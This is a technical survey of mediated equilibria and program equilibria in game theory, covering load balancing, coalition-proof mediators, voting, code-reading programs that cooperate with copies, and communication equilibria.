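The slower the slow machine, the more often the mediator must swap the jobs. When the slow machine is 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83, times as slow as the fast one, the swaps add exactly as much to the total as they save. The mediator then can't improve on having both jobs share the fast machine, for a total of 11.66 against an optimum of 9.66. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two jobs with proportional delays, so the total in the best mediated equilibrium is never more than (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.2071, times the optimum. For three or more jobs, they could show only that the ratio is at most 2.618, and they found no example above 1.2071.

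The guarantee no longer holds when jobs differ in size and delays are arbitrary. Davis and colleagues show that the best Nash equilibrium has at most Δ times the optimal cost, where Δ is the total size of all jobs divided by the size of the smallest. They also show that in the worst games, the best mediated equilibrium has Δ times the optimal cost.

This is consistent with the characterization, under which an acting mediator can achieve nearly anything, because a game's optimum can leave a player below their security level. Suppose there are two jobs, of sizes 1 and 9. The fast machine has a delay of 0 for loads up to 9 and 1 for a load of 10. The slow machine has a delay of 1.1 for the small job alone and 100 for any load of 9 or more. The optimum puts the small job on the slow machine and the large job on the fast one, for a weighted total delay of 1.1. But the small job's owner can guarantee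 a delay of at most 1 by choosing the fast machine, so the mediator has to offer them a delay of at most 1 for delegating.

The gap is only 0.1, but the mediator can close it only by sending the large job to the slow machine, where it waits 100. To compensate the small job, the mediator would have to do this at least a tenth as often as it sends the small job to the slow machine, which would add ten times as much delay as it saves. The best it can do is put both jobs on the fast machine, for a total delay of 10, which is already a Nash equilibrium. A dictator would simply impose the increase in the small job's delay from 1 to 1.1.

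Such a bound describes the hardest games, and in others a mediator helps a great deal. Davis and colleagues also show that the best correlated equilibrium can have up to Δ times the cost of the best mediated one.

The results also depend on how the delays are combined. If the goal is to minimize the longest delay, the best Nash equilibrium is already optimal, so a mediator cannot improve on it. If the goal is to minimize the sum of the delays, counting every job equally regardless of its size, the gap between the best mediated equilibrium and the optimum can grow without limit as the number of jobs rises, even with proportional delays.

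### Groups that leave together

So far we have considered only one player leaving at a time. A group might also leave together, and the mediator's table may not contain a threat strong enough to deter them.

In 1959 Aumann proposed strong equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no group of players can deviate together and make every member better off. Tennenholtz observes that such equilibria rarely exist. The definition covers groups of one, so a strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium. It also covers the group of all players, so there must be no other outcome that everyone prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, no outcome meets both requirements.

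Advice can also be stable against deviations by groups. *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* (Heller, 2010) studies mediators that give recommendations in several stages. It shows that if no group can gain by planning a deviation before the first recommendation, none can gain by planning one later. But such advice must still be a correlated equilibrium, so it cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

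A strong mediated equilibrium is a mediated equilibrium in which no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. The mediator's table for the prisoner's dilemma qualifies because a single player who leaves drops from 2 to 1, and no cell gives both players more than 2.

In larger games, a mediator may be unable to stop players from leaving together. Suppose three players can divide 6 units by majority. Each names a partner and a whole number of units to keep. If two players name each other and their numbers add up to 6, they get what they named and the third gets nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. A mediator could give each player 2 on average, and no player would gain by leaving alone. But two players who leave together can take 3 each, and the mediator, playing for the third, cannot stop them. The same problem arises with any other division, because some pair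 gets at most 4 between them and can agree on a split of 6 that gives both more.

Tennenholtz reports that he and Monderer proved that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is balanced if its core, the set of payoff combinations that no group can improve on by its own efforts, is not empty. The majority game is not balanced because its core is empty.

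The other result covers only groups of limited size. An equilibrium is k-strong if no group of at most k players can gain by leaving. If n players play a symmetric game and k! divides n, then there is a k-strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. When k = 1, this holds for any number of players, as shown above. When k = 2, it requires an even number of players, and the majority game with three players has no such equilibrium. Tennenholtz points out that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could protect the best outcome against every group of up to five members in any symmetric game they played.

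A counting argument shows why divisibility matters. The mediator shuffles roles in a best cell, whose total payoff W is the highest possible, so each player expects W/n. If some group of k players could guarantee its members more than W/n on average, whatever the others did, then any other group of k could do the same, because the game is symmetric. When k divides n, the players can be split into groups of k, and if every group used such a strategy at once, the total would exceed W. That is impossible, so no group of k has such a guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the remaining players then have a joint draw that holds the group's average to W/n or less, so at least one member doesn't gain and has no reason to join. If k! divides n, every group size up to k divides n, and the argument covers them all.

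With three players and groups of two, one player is left over, and the pair can gain at that player's expense.

Protection against groups also makes the mediator's table harder to fill in. Deterring deviations by single players takes only n + 1 entries, but deterring deviations by every group takes an entry for every possible set of delegating players, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with n. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives this growth as a reason strong mediated equilibria are difficult for a learning system to find.

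### Mediators that see what outsiders do

So far the mediator has known only which players stayed out. In some settings it can also see what these outsiders do. A router in a communication network, for example, handles everybody's messages, including those of users who choose their own routes. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study mediators with different amounts of this information. A fully informed mediator has a table that gives its clients' actions for every combination of delegators and outsiders' actions, so it can respond to what the outsiders do.

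A mediator that sees the outsiders' actions before it moves can make harsher threats. In the game with actions A and B, the mediator could only hold the outsider to 1/2, because it had to commit to a draw before knowing their choice. If it sees the outsider choose A, it plays H for both of its clients, and if it sees B, it plays T for both, so the outsider gets nothing either way. Randomizing no longer protects the outsider, because the mediator sees the resulting action. The security-level floor applies only when the mediator has to move without seeing the outsiders' actions. A fully informed mediator can push an outsider down to the best payoff they can guarantee with a single fixed action, which may be lower than their security level.

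The extra information also helps prevent deviations by groups. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's later paper *Group Dominant Strategies* describes a result for "minimally fair" games, in which all players have the same actions and any who choose the same action get the same payoff. This class includes games with jobs of different sizes on shared machines, which are not symmetric. With a fully informed mediator, the outcome that gives the worst-off player the highest payoff can be a strong equilibrium in every minimally fair game.

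The 2008 paper sets a much higher standard. Delegating is an equilibrium in group dominant strategies if, whatever the players outside a group do, the group has no joint action that all its members prefer to delegating. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz argue that this standard suits informed mediators in particular, because a group that sees what the others are doing will delegate only if the mediator has committed to play in the group's interest in that situation.

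The mediator for the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard while knowing only who delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game where this is enough. When the mediator has full information, they find solutions for games where people benefit from using the same facilities as others. They also show that no mediator can meet the standard in general when crowding hurts, as in job scheduling, or when one side's gain is the other's loss.

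Promises of money fill part of this gap. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz extend the costless promises from the first section to groups. A promise that costs nothing in the end can make an outcome an equilibrium in group dominant strategies exactly when the outcome is already a strong equilibrium. An informed mediator can turn the fairest outcome of any minimally fair game into a strong equilibrium, and costless promises can then make that outcome an equilibrium in group dominant strategies.

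*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses a related design. Every player submits an action and chooses whether to delegate, so the mediator also learns what the delegating players would have done alone. It can respond to every player's action and choice, but it can replace only the actions of players who delegate.

### Honest voting with a threat behind it

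Elections are a natural test for group threats, since voters often gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible winners has this problem. For some set of preferences, a voter who knows how the others will vote can gain by lying, even if everyone else is honest. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia ask what changes if a mediator can cast votes for those who delegate.

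They begin with three voters who rank five candidates under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, and so on down to 0.

| | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | a | b | c | d | e |
| **Voter 2** | b | a | c | d | e |
| **Voter 3** | d | c | b | a | e |

If all three voters are honest, b wins with 9 points to 8 for a. Voter 1 prefers a and can make a win by moving b to the bottom of the ballot and e up to second place, which cuts b to 6 points. A mediator acting for the other two voters can respond by ranking e first and a last on both their ballots. Candidate e then wins, which is the worst result for voter 1, so voter 1 does better to vote honestly.

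A lone voter is usually easy to deter like this, because under any reasonable rule a large majority can elect whomever it likes. Groups are harder to deter, as Peleg and Procaccia show with an example of five voters under plurality rule, where each voter names one candidate. Candidate a would win with two votes, but the other three voters all rank a last. If those three agree on b, b wins three votes to two, and the remaining two voters can't change the result. As far as Peleg and Procaccia know, groups can manipulate every common voting rule even when a mediator can punish them.

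In their characterization, which winners can survive depends on what the mediator sees. They consider only definite votes, with no lotteries. If the mediator sees the votes of those who don't delegate, it can respond to them. A winner then survives unless some group has a fixed set of votes that guarantees a result all its members prefer, whatever the others do.

A mediator that sees only who has left must use a response fixed in advance. Because the table is public, the group that leaves can look up this response and choose its votes accordingly. A winner is then safe only if, for every group that might leave, there is some set of opposing votes that the group cannot successfully counter. In social choice theory, the two sets of safe winners are the cores of the α- and β-effectivity functions. An effectivity function lists, for each group, the sets of candidates from which the group can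 force the winner to come. Under α the group must choose its votes before seeing the other votes, while under β it may choose them afterwards.

Peleg and Procaccia use the characterization to construct voting rules under which voting honestly is always a mediated equilibrium, even when groups of voters can deviate together. One family, which they call feasible elimination procedures, already existed and requires the mediator to know only which voters have left. With a better-informed mediator, they obtain other rules in which each voter must also pick a whole number that helps choose among several acceptable winners.

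### Bad tables, old equilibria and costly threats

The theorems show that a good outcome can be an equilibrium with the right table, but not that players will reach it.

Every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when a mediator is added. If everyone is playing one and nobody delegates, a player who delegates alone gets a draw from a fixed distribution over their own actions. They could have made that draw themselves, so delegating can't improve their payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the social dilemmas it uses to test language models, where universal defection is still an equilibrium with a mediator. This is a mild problem in the prisoner's dilemma, since delegating weakly dominates defecting. It is more serious in Aumann's game, where both of the original pure-strategy equilibria survive and a player who delegates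 while the other plays for themselves may get nothing.

Someone also has to choose the table, and the security-level condition allows some poor choices. In Aumann's game, a mediator could draw (a1, b2) three quarters of the time and (a2, b1) the rest. Each player would expect only 1, half of what the worst correlated equilibrium gives them, but given the threats described above, neither would gain by leaving. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could choose at random between having both players cooperate and having only the row player cooperate. The row player would then expect 1, the same as without a mediator, while the column player would expect 2.5.

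Offering players several mediators can replace a prisoner's dilemma with a coordination problem. Narahari considers a dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. One contract has both players cooperate. Another tosses a coin to decide who gets the 6, so each player gets 3 on average. If the players sign different contracts, each counts as a lone signatory, so both defect and get 1 each. Everyone signing the better contract is an equilibrium, but so is everyone signing the worse one. In a third equilibrium, each player picks the worse contract two thirds of the time and expects only 5/3, less than they would get if both signed either contract. Tewolde and colleagues call finding a good mediator the critical task, and have the language models in their experiments propose and vote on mediators.

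Carrying out a threat can hurt the players it is meant to protect. In the Borda example, all three voters rank e last, so the two honest voters would punish the liar by electing the candidate they like least. Peleg and Procaccia compare this punishment to pressing a red button. The load-balancing mediator with n equal jobs has a milder form of the problem. If one owner stays out and uses the second machine, the mediator could spare nearly all its clients any delay by sending one of them to the first machine. It has to let all of them wait instead, because otherwise the owner would gain by staying out. The threat works only if the clients cannot persuade the mediator to drop it.

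Many good outcomes don't need such harsh measures. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can secure any cell that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium, with no threat beyond a return to that equilibrium. In Aumann's game, everyone prefers the cell worth 4 each to the mixed equilibrium worth 2.5 each. If only one player delegates, the mediator can choose that player's action by tossing a fair coin, which leaves the other player with 2.5 whatever they do. The harsher threats matter for outcomes that leave someone worse off than in every Nash equilibrium of the original game. The prisoner's dilemma has no such outcomes above the security levels, and the punishment there is to defect, which a player facing a defector would want to do anyway.

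## Reading each other's code compared with using a mediator

An acting mediator learns who has delegated before it plays, so it can punish a player who stays out. Players can make the same kind of threat without a mediator if each can read the others' plans before anyone acts. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Every program receives the text of the others and then picks an action in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

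Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium", but the idea is older. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld dates it to about 1984 and says that researchers reinvented it several times.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the text of the two players' programs. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

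The program responds only to the other program's text, so it never has to work out what the other program will do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Tennenholtz also bans loops from his programming language, so every program finishes.

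Submitting the copy-only program resembles delegating to the mediator for the prisoner's dilemma, but it is riskier. Delegating weakly dominated the other actions, whereas this program dominates no other, because the column player might submit the same rule with an extra space. The row player would then get 1 by submitting the original text and 2 by submitting the text with the extra space.

Tennenholtz extends the construction to any game with any number of players. The shared text lists a target mixed strategy for each player and, for each player i, the mixed strategies that the others will use to punish i. If all the texts match, each program plays its target strategy. If only player i's text differs, the other programs play the strategies that punish i.

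This gives a folk theorem, a result that every feasible payoff combination above some minimum can be an equilibrium outcome. A combination is feasible here only if the players can reach it by mixing independently. Each player's minimum, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point, is the most that player can get once the others have chosen the independent mixes that are worst for that player. The threat point equals the security level in two-player games, but it can be higher with three or more players because the punishers can't coordinate their random choices.

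A mediator has an advantage on both counts because it can draw its clients' actions jointly. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with showing that their mediators generalize Tennenholtz's programs. But some of the mediator's advantage may come from its random draws, which players might be able to produce themselves.

### A coin that neither player controls

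The battle of the sexes is a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| **First place** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Second place** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players want equal payoffs. If the row player chooses the first place with probability p and the column player independently does so with probability q, they expect 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), respectively. These are equal only when pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so q = 1 − p. Each player then expects 3p(1 − p), which is at most 3/4, at p = 1/2, where the players miss each other half the time. If they instead choose the place with a shared toss of a fair coin, they always meet and each expects 3/2.

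So the copy-only programs do worse here than a public coin toss, at least for players who insist on equal shares. Kalai and colleagues give a game in which both the shared coin and the threat are necessary.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting dominates relinquishing, so a recommending mediator can't get the players more than 2 each. Copy-only programs can do somewhat better. If each player relinquishes independently with probability x, each expects (1 − x)(2 + 8x), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at x = 3/8. An acting mediator can toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which gives each player 5 on average.

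Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that each player submits one definite program, and he left mixtures of programs for later work. Mixtures give the players the shared coin toss they otherwise lack. Before submitting, each player tosses a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into the program. The programs ignore this digit when they compare texts, and if everything else matches, they add the two digits. In the battle of the sexes, both choose the first place if the sum is even and the second if it is odd.

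Neither player can bias the result. If the row player always writes 0, the column player's digit is still a fair coin toss, so the sum is even half the time. The row player can't choose a digit after seeing the other one, because the players submit their programs simultaneously. A program that read the other digit and used it differently would have a different text and trigger the punishment.

This device is a jointly controlled lottery. Kalai and colleagues use a version that can produce any distribution over the game's cells. Each player submits a description of the distribution, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and keep the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per cell, with each segment's length equal to its cell's probability, and play the cell whose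 segment contains the result. If the descriptions differ, the devices play the fallback actions.

Kalai and colleagues use this lottery to prove a complete folk theorem for two players. Every feasible payoff combination that gives both players at least their security levels is an equilibrium outcome, including combinations that require correlation. An acting mediator can achieve exactly the same payoffs. Participation is voluntary, since each player can still choose an action in the original game without committing to anything. The exact theorem needs infinitely many devices except in a narrow class of games, but a finite set is enough for distributions whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/n.

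The fallback action requires some secrecy. In some games the worst punishment is a random mix of actions, so the player has to draw the punishing action beforehand and write it into the device. An opposing device that could read this action would play the best reply to it. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by excluding such devices from the set players may choose from.

Fortnow's programs don't need to hide the punishment, because they respond to the deviator's action. They carry random strings of bits, which they add digit by digit in the same way. If one of them faces an unfamiliar program, it runs that program to find its action, then plays the response that hurts the other player most. The programs can't randomize, so the deviator will play the action found this way. This can hold a deviator to the best payoff they can guarantee with a single fixed action, which is the same payoff a fully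 informed mediator can hold them to.

Fortnow allows arbitrary programs, including ones that never finish. He multiplies each player's payoff by δ, a number slightly below 1, for every step their program takes, and gives nothing to a player whose program runs forever. The programs then reach approximately the intended payoffs, with a small reduction for computing time. Because of this discounting, a player whose intended payoff is exactly what they could guarantee alone would rather pick the safe action at once.

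Letting programs run each other can create an equilibrium even where the original game has none. In Fortnow's example, two players each name a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because some player could always do better by naming a larger number. In the program game, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the other program is identical to it. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names a number one higher. Each player then gets almost 50, and a player who switches to a different program gets nothing.

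### When two players have to punish a third

With three players, the jointly controlled lottery can still correlate the actions everyone agrees on. Punishing a deviator is harder because the other two need a joint random draw that the deviator can't see.

In the previous section's example, let player 3 be the one who chooses between A and B. Player 3 gets a payoff of 1 from A unless players 1 and 2 both play H, and a payoff of 1 from B unless they both play T. Players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to an expected payoff of 1/2 with a mediator, but only to 3/4 if they randomize independently. The following analysis of how code sharing affects this gap was worked out for this report and does not come from the literature.

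Suppose players 1 and 2 each get 1 whenever player 3 gets nothing, and 0 otherwise. The plan is for player 3 to play A, player 1 to play H, and player 2 to play H with probability 0.4, which gives player 3 an expected payoff of 0.6. A mediator can sustain this plan because player 3 would get only 0.5 by leaving. With copy-only programs, player 3 would get 0.75 by leaving, so they can't sustain the plan.

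More elaborate text comparisons don't help. A program that only compares texts has a finite list of texts to check, so player 3 can add meaningless lines to a program until it matches none of them. Programs 1 and 2 then play a fixed pair of independent mixed strategies, and player 3 can submit a program that plays the best reply to them, which is worth at least 3/4.

A jointly controlled lottery makes the punishment less effective. Programs 1 and 2 could each carry a random digit and use the sum to decide whether both play H or both play T. But program 3 can read both digits, add them and pick the safe action, which gives player 3 a payoff of 1 every time. A public coin has the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues say that their theorem extends to any number of players when punishers can correlate their actions. Such correlation is possible in their model because Kalai and colleagues choose which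 devices exist and can leave out any that would react to the draw.

However, programs 1 and 2 don't need a coin if they can work out player 3's mixed strategy exactly. Tennenholtz's programs output a mixed strategy, and the random draw happens afterwards. Say program 3's mixed strategy plays A with probability p. If p is at least 1/2, programs 1 and 2 both play H, and player 3 gets 1 − p. Otherwise they both play T, and player 3 gets p. Either way, player 3 gets at most 1/2. Programs 1 and 2 coordinate because they do the same calculation.

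In every game, opponents who know a player's mixed strategy can choose the combination of actions that minimizes that player's expected payoff, which leaves the player with at most their security level. With any number of players, programs that can evaluate a deviator's mixed strategy can therefore punish as harshly as a mediator that knows only who has delegated.

The calculation assumes that program 3 chooses p without running the other programs. Player 3 could instead submit a program that runs programs 1 and 2, finds out whether they will play H or T, and picks the safe action. But programs 1 and 2 have to run program 3 to evaluate it, and program 3 then runs them again, so the simulation never ends.

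The outcome then depends on how the game treats programs that don't finish. If they earn nothing, as in Fortnow's model, player 3 has no reason to create the loop, although the punishers get nothing either. Fortnow leaves open the case of more than two players. If programs 1 and 2 instead give up after a fixed number of steps and toss separate coins, player 3 can submit a program that runs longer than that before choosing an action. The payoff from leaving is then 3/4 again.

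A program's mixed strategy is often too hard to calculate, so other programs can only run it and see what it does. Suppose program 3 randomizes while running, and the punishers, programs 1 and 2, each run it an odd number of times with their own random numbers. Each then plays H if most of its runs gave A. If player 3 tosses a fair coin, each punisher is independently equally likely to see a majority of As or of Bs. They disagree half the time, and player 3 gets 3/4.

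No other way of using such samples does better. Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that programs 1 and 2 play H, both of which vary continuously with p. Player 3 expects

1 − p × h₁h₂ − (1 − p) × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂).

If h₁ + h₂ = 1 for some p, then h₁h₂ and (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) both equal h₁(1 − h₁), which is at most 1/4, so player 3 gets at least 3/4 by choosing that p. If h₁ + h₂ is above 1 for every p, player 3 can always play B and get 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), which is more than 3/4. If it is below 1 for every p, always playing A gives 1 − h₁h₂, which is also more than 3/4. No other case is possible because h₁ + h₂ is continuous in p. Independent samples therefore don't narrow the gap at all, however many there are, although exact knowledge of p closes it.

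### Programs that run each other

Running other programs is attractive despite these problems, because comparing texts is brittle. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs would defect against each other.

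A program can instead search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of it cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other's search.

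The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of cooperation meet this condition, so the proof exists and both find it. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

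Proof-based programs tolerate differences in spacing and wording, but they must be able to prove things about their opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network, which is much easier to run than to analyse.

The obvious program of this kind runs its opponent and copies the result, but two of them would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the process stops with probability 1, after nine simulations on average if ε is 0.1. The last program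 in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If the opponent cooperates with probability q in the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. If ε is below 1/2, this payoff is highest at q = 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

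Changing a program's text without changing its behaviour has no effect on this result. Programs built on different principles can also cooperate, which is the subject of Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). He tells Filan that his program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other. One drawback is that his program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, while the copy-only program and the mediator would defect against it and earn 3 instead of 2.

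Oesterheld's method doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that the process stops with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or one in nine when ε is 0.1. Even with two players, the program is limited because it can react only to one simulated action.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.07, the count is two. Each program then runs every program, including itself, on the sequence without its first number, which gives a count of one. It also runs them on the sequence without its first two numbers, which gives a count of zero. A program that counts zero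 acts without running any program.

The programs in effect simulate a repeated game, with the count as the number of earlier rounds. Each program checks everyone's actions in those rounds before choosing its own, so it can identify who deviated first. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the count, but many are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

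With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem for any number of players. Their programs can sustain every feasible payoff combination, including those that require correlated play, that gives each player strictly more than the threat point. The bound is the threat point rather than the security level because the deviator's program can also read the shared random sequence, so the punishers can't use it for a hidden draw. In the game with A and B, the bound is therefore 3/4.

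Without shared randomness, the programs can reach far fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead try to run off with 14, which leaves nothing for those who cooperated. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop anyone from running off. Two pirates can therefore deter the third only if both hire lawyers.

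Suppose pirate 1's program runs off with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, and pirate 1 can arrange that each detects the deviation at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 expects 14 − 5 × 9/16, or about 11.19, when running off and 10 − 9/16, or about 9.44, when cooperating. The average is 10.75, more than the 10 from always cooperating. If the other pirates punish by running off themselves, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

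Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about the others only by simulating them can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. Programs that compare text can, because if pirate 1's text is different, both of the other programs detect it and hire lawyers every time. Replacing text comparison with simulation makes the programs less brittle, but without shared randomness it also limits the outcomes they can sustain.

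This disadvantage disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The prisoner's dilemma in the first table is an example, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In such games, the effect of a punishment depends on how often each punisher acts, not on whether they act at the same moment. Simulation without shared randomness can then sustain every payoff combination that independent mixing can produce and that gives each player strictly more than the threat point.

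Letting only one player simulate the other can also help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run is fair. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 1/4, where it equals $2.25, so player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. If player 1 runs the program twice and requires both runs to be fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. Both players can then rely on the exchange, provided that player 2's program acts without running player 1's.

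Players may be able to create the shared sequence themselves with a jointly controlled lottery. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random bit string in their program, and that the programs combine these strings into a seed for a common sequence. A finite seed limits how long the simulated game can last, and a program that could detect the last possible round could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the seed is long, but leave the details to future work.

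With shared randomness, the programs must also match in some respects again. Oesterheld tells Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but that the correspondence with repeated games no longer holds. If the programs use different public sources of randomness, they are in the same position as if they had no shared source. They must also guard against private randomness, so in the folk theorem a player whose program uses it can be punished even if the use is harmless.

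The table compares these arrangements. In all the ones that share code, players must also be sure that the program they read is the one that will act.

| Arrangement | Trust in a third party | Exposed code | Shared randomness | Matching programs | Payoffs it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending mediator | To draw as announced and keep advice private | No | The mediator supplies it | No | Those of correlated equilibria |
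| Acting mediator that sees only who delegates | To play by its published rule | No | The mediator supplies it | No | All feasible payoffs at or above security levels |
| Copy-only programs (Tennenholtz) | None | Yes | No | Identical text | Payoffs from independent mixing, at or above threat points |
| Devices with a joint lottery, two players (Kalai and colleagues) | None, if the set of allowed devices is fixed | Yes, except the fallback action | The players create it | Same description of the target | All feasible payoffs at or above security levels |
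| Programs that carry random bits and run a deviator, two players (Fortnow) | To charge for computing time | Yes | The players create it | Identical apart from the random bits | Close to any feasible payoffs at or above what a single fixed action guarantees, with minor exceptions |
| Simulation with shared randomness (Cooper and colleagues) | None, if the random source is reliable | Enough to run it | Yes | Same ε and same random source | All feasible payoffs strictly above threat points |
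| Simulation without shared randomness (Cooper and colleagues) | None | Enough to run it | No | Compatible simulation rules | Some payoffs from independent mixing; all of those strictly above threat points if payoffs are sums of separate contributions |

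## Mediators when players have private information

So far, every player has known all the payoffs. In many deals and disputes, though, each side knows something the other doesn't, such as how much it values an item or how strong its army is. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. In a Bayesian game, chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player learns only their own type, then all choose actions at the same time. A mediator can ask the players for their types before advising them or acting for them, but the players may lie.

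### A sale in which honesty has a cost

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, works through a sale between one seller and one buyer. The item is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each player's two possible values are equally likely, and the seller's value is independent of the buyer's. Myerson calls a seller with value $0 or a buyer with value $100 weak, because they would accept a wide range of prices, and calls the other types strong. Both sides can gain from a trade unless both are strong, so a trade is worthwhile three quarters of the time.

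Suppose the mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between them. An honest weak seller gets $10 from a strong buyer and $50 from a weak one, or $30 on average. A weak seller who claims to be strong sells nothing to a strong buyer but gets $90 from a weak one, or $45 on average. The weak seller therefore lies, and a weak buyer has the same reason to lie. This plan is not incentive compatible, because incentive compatibility requires that no player gains by misreporting their type when the others are honest.

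The mediator can discourage false claims of strength by sometimes refusing to arrange a trade. Suppose two weak traders still trade at $50. If only one trader is weak, they trade with probability q, at a price that gives the weak trader a profit of y. A weak trader then expects qy/2 + 25 from honesty and q(100 − y)/2 from lying, so honesty pays if

q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The profit y can't exceed 20, or the strong trader would lose money. At y = 20, the highest possible q is 5/6, and a weak trader expects $33.33 whether or not they lie.

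This plan misses a worthwhile trade in 1/12 of encounters, and the traders' combined gain averages $33.33 instead of the possible $35. Myerson shows that no incentive-compatible plan misses fewer trades. The loss depends on who owns the item at the start. If the person who values it at $20 or $100 were the owner, a fixed price of $50 would produce every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a more general impossibility result in 1983 for traders with a continuous range of possible values.

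### Communication equilibrium

In Myerson's example, the traders accept any proposal that doesn't make them worse off. In general, a mediator that recommends actions has to make sure that players both report honestly and follow its advice. Vida and Forges (2011) describe the procedure in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*. Each player learns their type and privately reports a type to the mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that depends on the reports, and privately tells each player their own recommended action. The players then choose their actions. The plan is a communication equilibrium if being honest and obedient is a best response for each player when the others are too.

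Let μ(a, b | s, t) be the probability that the mediator recommends a and b when the row player reports s and the column player reports t. A row player of type s believes that the column player's type is t with probability p(t | s). The condition for the row player is

Σ p(t | s) × μ(a, b | s, t) × u(a, b; s, t) ≥ Σ p(t | s) × μ(a, b | s′, t) × u(r(a), b; s, t),

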